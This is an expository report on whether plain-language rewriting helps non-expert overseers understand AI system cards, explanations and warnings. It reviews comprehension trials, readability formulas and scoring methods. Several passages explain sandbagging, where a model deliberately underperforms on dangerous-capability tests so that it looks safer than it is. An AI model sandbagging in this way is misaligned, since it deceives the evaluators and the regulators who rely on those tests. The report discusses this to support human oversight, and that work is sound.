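# Making AI explanations and risk disclosures understandable to non-expert overseers

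## What must a non-expert overseer understand, and how is that measured?

Non-expert oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people without training in machine learning, the techniques engineers use to build AI systems from data, approve, question, regulate or contest these systems and their decisions. These overseers include legislators and their staff, regulators, company directors, officials who act on an AI system's recommendations, and members of the public affected by the results. Very few of them can examine a system themselves, so they rely on texts that specialists write. A model explanation describes why a system gave a particular output or how it generally decides. A model card is a structured document on one model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a developer's report, usually long, on the abilities, safety tests and safeguards of a system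 it has released. The warnings that users see on the screen are much shorter.

Specialists tend to write in the vocabulary of their own field, and an obvious remedy is to rewrite their texts in plain language. Experiments can test whether a rewrite improves lay readers' understanding, but most so far concern medicine, law, finance and privacy rather than AI. Whether readers who understand more also oversee better is a separate question and harder to test. Answering either question requires a measurable definition of understanding, which depends on what the reader has to do next.

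### Three readers

In November 2026, 26 members of the US House of Representatives founded a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the caucus intends to seek out experts who can help lawmakers with complicated decisions on AI. Congress employed such experts until it lost its in-house technology think tank in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argued for rebuilding it. For now, generalist staff presumably do much of the reading.

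Suppose one of those staff, a legislator's aide, opens Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model. In the executive summary, the company writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", but it doesn't define the word there. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, explains that sandbagging models "strategically underperform during evaluations". A model that could do something dangerous does it badly on purpose during testing. An aide who doesn't know this won't understand why the sentence is in the summary. The findings about dangerous abilities come largely from tests, and a model that failed those tests on purpose would look safer than it is. After reading, the aide should be able to say what the developer looked for,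 what it concluded, and how far "did not find" depends on how hard it looked. The aide then has to turn that understanding into a question for a hearing or a clause in a bill.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an AI system recommends that a caseworker in a benefits office refuse a claim. A short explanation lists the factors that counted most, including three changes of address in a year. The caseworker, who has little time, must approve the refusal or send it back. To do that well, they need to notice when the listed factors have an innocent cause that the system had no data on. The paper file may show, for instance, that the claimant spent the year moving between shelters. Approving a wrong refusal because the system recommended it is an example of what researchers call overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

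Another reader is the chatbot user who asks about the dose of a medicine and sees a warning in small type under the answer that the assistant can make mistakes. They have perhaps a second to spare for the warning. They need to be able to tell from it which answers need checking, and to check those answers before acting.

### Finding, understanding, applying, deciding

All three readers might say they "understood" the text but mean quite different things. The table below divides understanding into four outcomes and gives a sample test question for each reader.

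| Outcome | Aide with a system card | Caseworker with a recommendation | Chatbot user with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | What level of alignment risk does the developer report? | Which factor counted most in this refusal? | Does the notice cover answers about medicines? |
| Understanding it | What would a sandbagging model be doing? | Does a high weight on address changes make moving house proof of fraud? | Does the notice mean this answer is wrong, or that it may be? |
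| Applying it to a new case | A model fails a chemistry test in the laboratory and does the same task well for customers. Could that be sandbagging? | With one address instead of three, would the recommendation change? | Which of these five answers need a check? |
| Deciding well | Should the member press for outside testing? | Approve the refusal or send it back? | Take the dose or ring a pharmacist? |

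A reader can find a fact without understanding it. Asked what Anthropic's monitoring did not find, the aide can copy out "sandbagging" and score full marks without knowing what it means. A reader can also copy a rating accurately and be misled because the document contains an error. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of an earlier card, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had given the alignment risk, meaning the risk of catastrophic harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions, as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. An aide who compared the uncorrected summary with the September card would have seen "low" in both and had no visible reason to ask what had changed.

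Readers show that they understand a statement by restating it in their own words and drawing the conclusions it supports and no others. For example, "We did not find any" is a weaker claim than "there were none", so a reader who treats the two as equal has not understood the sentence, even if they found it.

Applying goes a step further, because the test question describes a situation that isn't in the text. *ReLay* (2026), a study of AI-written plain-language summaries of medical research, labels each question as low or high in cognitive demand. The labels draw on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme educators use to order learning goals from simple recall upwards, so the researchers can check whether a gain extends beyond recall. Studies of model explanations use a similar test called forward simulation, in which a person predicts what an AI system will decide on a new case.

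Good decisions depend on more than a good text. The caseworker also needs time and the authority to say no, and the aide needs a view on how much risk is worth accepting, which no system card can supply. This makes decisions hard to score. An experimenter can pick benefit cases whose correct outcome is already known and count how often caseworkers reach it, but a vote on a bill has no known correct answer. Decisions are also not a very reliable measure of understanding. The chatbot user who rings a pharmacist may do so because they understood the warning or because they always check with one.

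Perceived understanding, meaning how well readers say they understood, is easy to measure with one question on a five-point scale, but it can change quite differently from test scores. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025) reports a large trial at Google in which participants answered questions on a text and rated their confidence in each answer. Simplified texts brought only modest gains in right answers in many subjects, while confidence and the feeling of ease rose significantly. The researchers concluded that a rise in confidence is not a good proxy for a rise in comprehension. This is a problem for oversight, because an aide who wrongly believes they have understood a passage probably won't ask for help.

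Preference for a format is even weaker evidence of understanding, because people may prefer a coloured label or a chat window to a page of text and learn no more from it. Preference still matters for system cards, since it can affect whether people open them.

### Plain language, and what a readability score measures

The International Plain Language Federation's *What is plain language?* defines a text as plain if its wording, structure and design let the intended readers easily find what they need, understand it and use it. The federation and its three founding bodies adopted that definition in 2014. It also underlies ISO 24495-1, the standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023. The federation sums up the standard's four principles as relevant, findable, understandable and usable. The standard contains roughly 485 ideas, and by the federation's count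 only 7% of them concern word choice.

Whether an AI document is plain depends on its readers, so it can use any word they know. "Sandbagging" is plain language in a memo between people who test models, but not in a summary meant for Congress. The federation holds that the only way to be sure a document works is to try it on a sample of its readers. The contents list published by Standards Australia (2024) shows that the standard has headings on evaluation during drafting, evaluation with readers, and continued evaluation once the document is in use.

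Testing with readers costs money and takes weeks. A readability score takes a second. It is a number that software computes from surface features of a text, such as the length of its sentences and words, and it often takes the form of a US school grade. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "The model can sandbag its evals" ("evals" is short for "evaluations") has six words and nine syllables, or 1.5 syllables per word. The Flesch-Kincaid formula puts it at grade 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 4.45. By this measure a child midway through fourth grade should be able to read it, but few adults outside the field could say what it means. A lay reader has a better chance of understanding "The model can deliberately score low on tests of its abilities." That sentence has eleven words and nineteen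 syllables, which puts it at grade 9.1. The formula rates the clearer sentence more than four grades harder, mainly because "deliberately" and "abilities" are long words.

One sentence is a very small sample for the formula, which was designed for passages. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed it to grade US Navy training manuals (*Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, 1975). They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, which placed each person at a school grade. Each person also read nine of eighteen passages from Navy manuals, with every fifth word blanked out, and tried to fill in the gaps. A passage received the grade at which half the readers filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly, a score that earlier work had equated with about 75% on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then fitted an equation to predict those grades from sentence length and syllable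 count.

The formula is based on a real test of comprehension, but with one particular readership, and Kincaid and colleagues stated that the new formulas were specifically for Navy use. Even for those readers, the formula was imprecise. In the researchers' table, its grades differ from the measured grades by about 2.1 on average, and by more than three for five of the eighteen passages. A passage on when to salute had a measured grade of 5.8 and a formula grade of 9.3, probably because sailors already knew when to salute. A passage on the construction of rope had a measured grade of 16.1 and a formula grade of 11.8. They derived the formula from these same passages, so there is no reason to expect smaller errors on a system card.

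A writer can also lower the score without helping readers. Kincaid and colleagues pointed out that when a formula includes sentence length, it is fairly simple to cut sentences in two. Splitting every thirty-word sentence into two of fifteen words lowers the grade by 0.39 × 15, or nearly six school years, even if every hard word stays.

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen popular readability metrics, and six newer ones that rely on language models or similar software, with human labels in five collections of English texts. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures rank every pair of texts in the same order and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The Flesch-Kincaid grade reached 0.58 on its best collection, a set of answers to "why" questions. On summaries of scientific papers, the texts in the study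 closest to AI documentation, it reached only 0.15, which the study did not count as statistically significant. In a collection without ties, 0.15 would mean that the formula and the human labels put about 58 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 by chance.

Belem and colleagues also ranked all the metrics on each collection and averaged the ranks, with 1 as the best. The Flesch-Kincaid grade averaged 11.6, and the best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6. Three methods that prompt a language model to judge the text averaged between 2.4 and 3.2. But another model-based metric, a specially trained "readability" rater, averaged 21.0, worse than every traditional measure. To see why formulas misjudge readability, the researchers went through the reasons people had given for 90 of their ratings. Wording came up most often, but people also considered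 two things the Flesch-Kincaid formula doesn't measure, the topic (such as whether a concept belongs in high school or in a university course) and whether the writer had used an example or an analogy.

These results concern how hard a text seems or was meant to be. The human labels were ratings of reading level, the level at which a science writer had pitched a summary, or the school grade for which a lesson was intended. No readers were tested on what they understood, so a language model that matches these labels well might still be a poor guide to comprehension. The Google trial showed that perceived difficulty and test scores can differ. Researchers still use the old formulas mainly because human evaluation is slow and expensive, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a study of how researchers assess plain-language summaries. A formula can reasonably flag a draft with forty-word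 sentences, but it cannot support a claim that legislators will understand the text.

### How a comprehension trial works

Supporting that claim requires asking readers questions that have right and wrong answers, and comparing readers who saw the rewrite with readers who did not. The Google trial is a good model because it was large and its designers reported what went wrong in their three pilots.

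Guidroz and colleagues began with 31 excerpts from six areas: biomedical papers, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computer science. For each excerpt they wrote two multiple-choice questions with five options, and at least two researchers reviewed each question. No one working on the questions saw the simplified versions, which one of Google's Gemini language models had produced. This precaution matters because a question-writer who has seen the simplified version will tend to ask about the points it makes well and not about what it left out, which biases the test in its favour.

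*ReLay* instead required questions to be answerable from the plain-language summary alone. Three medical annotators selected those about a study's motivation and results and left out those about its methods. This rule is reasonable for comparing one kind of plain summary with another, but it would favour the summary in a comparison with the original abstract. A reader of any trial of rewritten AI disclosures should therefore first check who wrote the questions and which version they were based on.

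The rewrite is compared with a control text, which in the Google trial was the unedited original excerpt. The control should be whatever readers would otherwise get, because almost any rewrite can look good next to a deliberately clumsy control.

The team then recruited 4,563 participants and, for each subject, screened out people who reported a background in it. The pilots had shown that prior expertise can distort results, since experts may answer from what they already know. The screening also left participants who roughly resemble non-expert overseers.

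Within each subject, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups, called arms. Three arms read the original text, the simplified text, or both, and answered questions with the text still in view (open-book). The other three read the same combinations but could not return to the text once the questions appeared (closed-book). Random assignment lets the researchers attribute differences in scores to the text, because better readers, hastier readers and people who already know about leases should appear in every arm in about equal numbers. The remaining differences should come from the wording and from chance, which statisticians can estimate.

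Each participant answered the two questions on a text, rated their confidence after each question, and rated how easy the task had been. With the text in view, readers of the originals got 44.3% of questions right and readers of the simplified versions got 48.2%, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was 1.6 to 6.3 points, which is consistent with a slight to moderate effect but hard to reconcile with no effect. When participants answered without the text in view, accuracy was up to about nine points lower for both versions, and readers of the simplified text still scored roughly four points higher.

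Whether an open-book or closed-book test is fairer depends on the overseer. Open-book scores better suit an aide who drafts hearing questions with the system card open, or a caseworker who sees the explanation on screen beside the claim. A chatbot user, however, reads a warning once and then reads a hundred answers over the following weeks. Only the closed-book score is of much use for that user, and even it tests memory over minutes rather than weeks.

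In their pilots, Guidroz and colleagues found that open-book questions about long texts may test information retrieval rather than comprehension, because people search for the matching phrase. They therefore shortened the excerpts. This was right for their purpose, but it means the trial measures understanding with most of the searching removed. That limits how well it applies to AI documents, since someone reading a system card of more than two hundred pages also has to find the relevant passages.

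Another limitation is that the questions were multiple-choice. The team had tried asking people to answer in their own words, which would be better evidence of understanding, but many answers were too short to score. Participants were paid to take the survey online, which gave them a reason to rush. Guidroz and colleagues accept that this probably lowered scores in every arm, and that readers with a real need for the material may respond differently. An aide with a hearing on Thursday is such a reader. A survey of this kind cannot settle whether a rewrite helps motivated people more, because they use what it offers, or less, because they would have worked through the original anyway.

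### Allowing for guesses

A score of 44% on a five-option test does not mean that readers knew 44% of the answers. Somebody who never looked at the text would get about 20% by picking at random. The usual correction starts from a simple picture of the reader, who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, hitting one time in *m* when there are *m* options. The expected share of right answers is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. Solving for *k* gives

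*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

With four options and a score of 70%, *k* is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, so the reader knew about 60% of the answers and got the other ten points by guessing. A raw score of 60% corresponds to 50% known on a five-option test, but only 20% on a true-or-false test. Raw percentages from different trials are therefore comparable only if the tests had the same number of options.

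In the Google trial, the correction lowers the scores from 44.3% and 48.2% to about 30% and 35%. The gap widens from 3.9 points to 4.9 because the formula multiplies every difference by *m*/(*m* − 1), here 1.25, so the correction cannot change which arm did better. It does indicate a lower level of understanding, since people who had read the simplified text and could still see it knew the answer to roughly one question in three.

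The formula oversimplifies how people answer in two ways, which have opposite effects on the score. Readers who can rule out two of five options and then guess will be right one time in three, so the correction credits them with knowledge they only half have. Readers drawn to a wrong option do worse than chance, and their corrected score can fall below zero. This second problem matters for AI documents. If a question offers "the model was slow" as one meaning of sandbagging and most readers choose it, they are worse placed than people with no idea, who would at least know to ask. A careful trial therefore reports which wrong answers people chose as well as how many they got right.

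## Does plainer wording improve understanding?

Trials of plainer wording have found gains in comprehension ranging from zero to more than thirty percentage points. The gain seems to depend mainly on what made the original hard to understand. Readers benefit most when a rewrite replaces or explains words they don't know. There is also good evidence that moving long definitions out of the middle of sentences helps. The evidence is much weaker for shortening words and sentences to reach a lower reading grade level. In the most useful trials, researchers changed the wording and tried to keep the content the same, although few managed this completely.

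### Google's trial, subject by subject

In the Google trial, simplification raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points overall, or 4.9 after correcting for guessing, but the gain varied a great deal between subjects. Guidroz and colleagues found a gain of 14.6 points on excerpts from biomedical papers (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6), compared with 5.5 in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 in law. After the same correction, the share of answers that readers knew rose by about 18 points in biomedicine and about four in law.

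About the same number of people took part in each subject, so for the overall gain to be 3.9 points, the two remaining subjects, biology and literature, must have averaged around zero or slightly below. Without the biomedical excerpts, the average gain would have been just under two points. The paper's discussion calls the gains in finance, technology and law significant, but they are uncertain too. Because the groups were similar in size, the margins of error should be close to the six points either way for the biomedical result, and a gain of 3.5 points would then be well within the range of chance.

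Readers' feelings changed more evenly. On five-point scales, their confidence in each answer rose by an average of 0.24 points, and their rating of how easy the task was rose by 0.33. Guidroz and colleagues report significant rises in confidence in subjects including biology and literature, where readers apparently became surer of their answers without getting more of them right. *From complexity to clarity*, a paper on simple writing about science, describes earlier research that may explain this. Most people find simple wording easier to take in, which makes it feel better, and they tend to rely on such feelings when they judge what they have read. A legislator's aide could get the same feeling from a smoothly written summary of a system card, whether or not they could answer questions about it.

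The three questions with the largest gains, of 38, 28 and 28 points, all concerned biomedical excerpts and depended on technical terms. One excerpt described a lung disease that involves "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" and "diffuse interstitial fibrosis". The simplified version described this as damage to the lung tissue and widespread scarring. The question was what happens to the lungs, and the right answer was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops. A reader who doesn't know that fibrosis means scarring will struggle to find that answer in the original. In another excerpt, "alcohol-induced locomotor stimulation" in mice was simplified to movement caused by alcohol, and readers had to recognise that the researchers had measured how much the mice moved.

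One of the biology excerpts, by contrast, came from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Its sentences are long and Victorian, but a modern reader knows nearly every word. The simplified version follows it almost sentence by sentence, and there was probably little to fix.

### How closely the rewrite kept to the original

A rewrite can raise scores by leaving out whatever is hard, so Guidroz and colleagues needed a measure of fidelity. They had a Gemini model break each original into single claims, match every claim to a passage in the rewrite, and list anything in the rewrite that had no match. The model then looked for eight kinds of error, which the researchers had weighted by how serious they considered them:

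| Error in the rewrite | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Less specific claim, off-topic addition or minor distortion | 1 |
| Missing claim or lost nuance | 2 |
| Significant distortion | 3 |
| False addition, or a true claim made false | 4 |

Another Gemini model rated readability from 1 to 10, and the researchers subtracted a tenth of the total penalty from that rating. Over 824 rounds, they used the resulting score to improve the simplifying model's instructions.

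Dividing by ten makes the penalties small. A missing claim takes 0.2 readability points off the score, so a rewrite that is one point more readable can lose four claims and still score higher. That may be fine for a curious person reading about malaria, but it would serve a legislator poorly if one of the missing claims was the main limitation of a safety test.

The rewrite of the lung excerpt produced the largest gain, but it also changed the meaning of a sentence. It replaced "increasingly recognized", which means that doctors identify the disease more often, with "becoming more common", which means that more people have it. Neither of the two questions on this excerpt covered the point, so the error could not affect the scores. The researchers acknowledge that simplification may have introduced inaccuracies, and that they could not tell whether distortion or chance explained the questions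 on which readers of the simplified text did worse.

### Consumer terms that nobody understood better

A British trial found no benefit from substantially lowering a text's reading grade. It was the last of six experiments in *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a report by the Behavioural Insights Team for the UK government's business department. The other five mostly tested layout, length and prompts to read.

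The sixth ran in July 2018 with 2,442 people, sampled to resemble the UK population. They read about 1,000 words of terms and conditions, covering cancellations and complaints, for a fictitious room-sharing website. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. One version used shorter words and sentences, which lowered the text's score on the Automated Readability Index, another formula that estimates a US school grade, from 13 to 8.5. Everyone then answered eight multiple-choice questions.

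Readers of the original terms got an average of 3.102 questions right. Readers of the more readable version scored 0.003 of a question lower, with a standard error of 0.108. The standard error measures how much such a difference would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

−0.003 ± 1.96 × 0.108 = −0.215 to 0.209

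Given this result, the largest plausible gain is about 0.21 of a question out of eight, or 2.6 percentage points. That would be about one more right answer for every five readers, out of forty questions between them. Readers' confidence in their understanding did not change significantly either.

This result only partly conflicts with the Google trial. The overall Google gain of 3.9 points lies outside the interval, but the average gain for non-medical subjects, just under two points, lies inside it. Both trials are compatible with a gain of a point or two when ordinary adults read a simplified text with few unfamiliar terms.

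The Behavioural Insights Team also looked at the 599 participants with no qualifications beyond GCSEs, the exams pupils in England usually take at sixteen. In this group, the readable version raised scores by 16.9%, or about half a question. If that gain is real, it matters for oversight, because people with less schooling should also be able to contest an AI system's decisions. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results, and they warned that the differences between versions disappeared once they included people with A-levels, the exams taken two years later.

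The 599 made up about a quarter of the sample, so if they gained half a question while the overall average stayed the same, everyone else must have lost about a sixth of a question. It is hard to see why shorter words would make better-educated readers understand less, so at least part of the apparent gain is probably chance.

### Vaccine advice and consent forms

Plain rewriting has a longer history in medicine than in most fields. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has guidelines for writing plain-language summaries of its reviews. *How to Put It Plainly?* (Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a review title, in which "advanced gastric and oesophago-gastric junction adenocarcinoma" became "advanced stomach cancer". In an earlier review, the same group found 33 empirical studies of plain-language summaries, but only eight compared different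 versions.

The same team of writers can make one text easier to understand but achieve little with another. Sayfi, Charide and colleagues (2024), in *A multimethods randomized trial found that plain language versions improved adults understanding*, chose two COVID-19 vaccine recommendations with similar content, one from the World Health Organization (WHO) and one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They worked with patients and Cochrane's network of health consumers to rewrite both in a plain-language format. They then gave 488 adults either the plain or the original versions, with seven comprehension questions.

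The plain version of the WHO recommendation raised the share of right answers by 19.8 percentage points, with an interval of 14.7 to 24.9. The plain version of the CDC recommendation raised it by only 3.9 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 8.3, which includes zero. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the subject matter can't explain it either. The CDC's original may have been easier to understand, which would have left less to improve.

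Sayfi and colleagues found that readers still rated the plain versions of both recommendations about 1.2 points higher on seven-point scales for accessibility and satisfaction. An agency relying on these ratings would have concluded that both rewrites worked equally well.

Consent forms for medical research resemble AI disclosures because specialists write them for lay readers who must then make a decision. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 attempts to help people understand what they were agreeing to. Some used videos or longer conversations, and others used "enhanced" consent forms. In the trials of enhanced forms that the reviewers could combine, understanding rose by 1.73 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical reader of an enhanced form would have scored higher than about 96% of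 the people who read a standard one.

But only 41% of the enhanced forms in the review produced a statistically significant improvement. Small trials often miss modest gains, but a gain as large as the average, 1.73 standard deviations, would usually show up with ten people in each group. A few very large effects have therefore probably pulled up the average. The reviewers also reported that the trials differed in what the control group received, how they tested understanding, and whether people were consenting to a real study. A hospital that adopts an enhanced form has a reasonable chance of a benefit, but it shouldn't expect one close to the average.

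A more recent trial shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of wording in a consent form. In *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024) had a plain-language expert rewrite four sections of a colorectal cancer trial's consent form. The Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 12.3 to 8.2. Among 192 adults in Georgia, the average score on fifteen true-or-false questions rose from 9.15 to 10.53. After the correction for guessing, the share of answers readers knew would have risen from 22% to about 40%.

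The design can't support that conclusion. Everyone answered the questions after reading the original form, and again later after reading the simplified form. Some of the improvement may come from having seen the material and the test before, as Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge. The published figures are also inconsistent. The average scores for the four sections add up to the reported total of 9.15 for the original form, but to only 9.69 for the simplified form, which would put the gain at about half a question instead of 1.4.

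The simplification also removed content. The section on the purpose of the study shrank from 416 words to 203, and it no longer mentions the tumour biopsy or the two scans that patients would need. Two cancer specialists had approved the rewrite as accurate and complete. Perhaps they thought the biopsy belonged elsewhere in the form, but a patient deciding whether to take part would surely want to know about it.

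### Unfamiliar terms

Spelling out abbreviations, one of the simplest edits, produced the largest gain. In *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022) recruited 60 patients with heart failure at three US hospitals. Half read text from health records containing ten common medical abbreviations, and half read the same text with the abbreviations spelled out. Average comprehension of the ten terms was 62% in the first group and 95% in the second.

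The results for single terms are more useful than the average:

| Abbreviation | Understood | Spelled out | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| hrs | 93% | hours | 100% |
| hx | 43% | history | 100% |
| HTN | 23% | hypertension | 97% |
| HF | 20% | heart failure | 100% |
| MI | 37% | myocardial infarction | 53% |

In a study by Grossman Liu and colleagues, all the patients had heart failure, yet only one in five of those who saw "HF" knew what it stood for. Clinicians had expected patients to know far more of the abbreviations than they did. Spelling out "hrs" made little difference because nearly everyone already understood it. Spelling out "MI" helped much less than spelling out "HF" because "myocardial infarction" was also unfamiliar. "Heart attack" would probably have worked better.

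The same distinction applies to AI documents. Most lay readers can understand "CBRN" once a writer spells it out as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear". Spelling out "RLHF" as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" may help no more than "myocardial infarction" did. The reader needs to know that people rated the model's answers and that the developer trained the model to produce answers that would get high ratings.

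In the first of two trials with German-speaking adults, Kerwer and colleagues tested whether to replace technical terms or define them. About 1,100 people each read two summaries of psychological research. One version left the terms unexplained, another defined them in a glossary at the end, and a third replaced them with everyday words, such as "feeling safe in relationships" for "secure attachment". After each summary, readers answered a four-option question on its main message.

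Readers of the version with everyday words got 68.8% of the questions about the main message right, compared with 63.6% for readers of the version with unexplained terms and 62.0% for those given a glossary. The advantage over unexplained terms is borderline, and it counts as significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which tests only for a gain. The glossary did not improve scores, but its readers rated the text as more understandable, by about 0.75 points on an eight-point scale.

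Kerwer and colleagues suggest that the problem was partly the position of the glossary. A reader who meets an unfamiliar word has to leave the sentence to find the entry, and may lose track of the argument. Google's simplifying model usually put the explanation beside the term, as in "emphysema, a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs". Kerwer and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but the large biomedical gain in the Google trial is some evidence that it helps.

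Explaining a term where it appears also helps overseers more than removing it. An aide who has read only that a model can "deliberately score low on tests" may not recognise the word "sandbagging" when a witness uses it at a hearing.

### Clauses inside clauses

Readers can know every word in a sentence and still lose its meaning when one clause is placed in the middle of another, a structure linguists call center-embedding. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with other kinds of English in a collection of about ten million words. Contracts had far more center-embedding, as well as more passive verbs, rare words and unusual capital letters. In two experiments with 184 people, the researchers then compared passages that contained such features with passages that had the same meaning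 but lacked them.

Nested clauses impaired recall the most. Rare words such as "lessee" also made the text harder, and readers did better with "tenant", according to *Objection*, an MIT News report on the study. Passive verbs and capital letters had no such effect, although plain-language guides commonly advise against the passive.

This invented rule on AI incidents is hard to follow: "A provider whose model, being any model trained with more than the amount of computing power that the regulator specifies, causes a serious incident must report it within three days." The reader has to keep "a provider whose model" in mind for sixteen words before learning what the model did, and then has to remember that the sentence is about the provider. The rule is easier to follow as two sentences: "A provider whose model causes a serious incident must report it within three days. This rule applies to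 any model trained with more than the amount of computing power that the regulator specifies." The second version keeps the legal threshold, so it is just as precise.

Martínez and colleagues found that they could usually replace the rare words and separate the nested clauses in legal texts without changing the meaning. They therefore reject some legal theorists' argument that complex ideas require complex drafting. A later experiment by the same team supports them. It tested 105 US attorneys, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News reported that lawyers recalled about 45% of what they had read in legalese and more than 50% of the plain-English equivalent, compared with about 38% and 45% to 50% for non-lawyers. Since plain English helped even lawyers, the results suggest that unfamiliar legal concepts are not the only reason legalese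 is difficult.

These experiments measured both recall and comprehension, mostly with short passages. A reader who remembers a clause can't necessarily work out what it requires in a new case. *What did I sign?* is reassuring on this point because it describes an earlier experiment on contracts in which plain English improved both recall and comprehension.

### Statistical detail

In the second trial by Kerwer and colleagues, including numbers in the summaries did no harm, although specialists who write for the public often worry about them. The researchers recruited 2,211 people with at least some interest in psychology and varied how the summaries reported the strength of a result. Some readers saw only a description in words, such as "medium-sized". Others saw the statistic with the description, a glossary explaining it, or both.

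In the more complicated summaries, readers who saw only the words got 69.3% of the questions right, and those who saw the words and the number got 68.6%. Adding the glossary to both lowered the score to 61.8%, although readers who saw the number and the glossary without the words got 69.5%. In the simpler summaries, the scores did not differ significantly. Readers found the versions with a glossary harder to read in both kinds of summary. Under Cochrane's guidelines, writers should explain any statistical term they include. For a reader who needs only the main finding, it may be better to describe the result in words and leave out the explanation.

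Explanations of method can also mislead. All the summaries in this trial described meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, and each included a short note on how such research works. Some readers got a longer note, which added that a meta-analysis can show whether an effect is stronger under some conditions than others. With the longer note, scores on the more complicated summaries fell from 70.1% to 64.8%. For one of those summaries, the original research had tested for such a difference and found no significant one, and Kerwer and colleagues suspect that the longer note led readers to expect a difference. A system card could have a similar effect if it explained at length how a test can detect a model sandbagging, then mentioned only briefly that the test had detected no sandbagging.

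In the first trial, the short note raised the share of readers who could correctly say what a meta-analysis is from 62.9% to 68.6%, but it had no significant effect on their understanding of the findings. Readers also became slightly more inclined to trust the meta-analysis over a single newer study that contradicted it, which was the right inference. A document for overseers may therefore benefit from a sentence or two on how much weight a kind of evidence deserves, though a full account of the statistics is not worth including.

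### Why the results differ so much

The table ranks the randomised comparisons by the change in the share of right answers. The tests had different formats, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Trial | Text | Main change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman Liu and colleagues | Abbreviations in health records | Spelled out | +33 |
| Sayfi and colleagues | WHO vaccine advice | Plain wording and format | +19.8 |
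| Guidroz and colleagues | Biomedical excerpts | AI simplification, with terms explained | +14.6 |
| Kerwer and colleagues | Psychology summaries | Technical terms replaced | +5.2 |
| Sayfi and colleagues | CDC vaccine advice | Plain wording and format | +3.9, not significant |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Five other subjects | AI simplification | about +2 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Room-sharing terms | Shorter words and sentences | 0 |

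One possible explanation is that harder originals leave more room for improvement. Guidroz and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger on questions that fewer than about 40% of readers of the original had answered correctly. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because a question that one group does badly on by chance will tend to look easier when another group answers it, whatever they have read. But each version of a biomedical question had roughly 130 readers, so chance could produce a difference of several percentage points but is very unlikely to produce one of 38.

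However, a text's difficulty alone doesn't predict how much plainer wording will help. Readers of the original room-sharing terms got only 39% of the questions right, yet the rewrite didn't improve comprehension. The source of the difficulty seems to matter more. Most people know the words used in rules about cancelling a room, but they have to keep track of a thousand words of deadlines and charges, and shortening the sentences doesn't reduce the number of either.

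Hurried reading could also hide a gain from plainer wording, since people who skim learn little from either version. The Google researchers worried that their paid survey-takers had rushed. But the Behavioural Insights Team paid participants about ten pence for each right answer, and plainer wording still did not improve their scores. Ten pence is a weak incentive, though, compared with having a benefit claim or a hearing at stake.

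Replacing a word helps only the people who didn't know it, as the results for "hrs" and "HF" show. Untangling a sentence should help almost everyone, because experts also have to remember the beginning until they reach the end. That would explain why lawyers benefited from plain English, although the versions they read differed in vocabulary as well as structure. It also fits *What did I sign?*, which found that legal language impaired inexperienced readers no more than experienced ones. In the cancer consent study, too, the change in scores did not depend on reading skill. Apart from the doubtful result for people with few qualifications, these trials offer little support for the common assumption that plain language mainly helps weak readers.

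A poor test could also miss a real improvement, but the test in the room-sharing experiment was sensitive enough to detect better understanding of particular terms. Another of the experiment's four versions kept the original wording and added worked examples of how the terms would apply. The examples raised scores by a statistically significant 9.6% on the four questions they covered. This makes the null result for shorter words and sentences harder to dismiss.

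Questions can also exaggerate a gain. In the lung example, the right answer contained the word "scarring", which was in the simplified text but not in the original. Some readers may have matched the word without understanding much about the disease. This can happen even when the question-writers have not seen the simplified text, because a question in everyday language nearly always shares more words with the plainer version. A question about a new case would be harder to answer by matching. According to the excerpt, the disease can leave lung volume almost normal while the lungs fail to exchange gases properly, so a tester could ask whether a patient with normal lung volume might still have it.

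## Do shorter documents, summaries and icons help?

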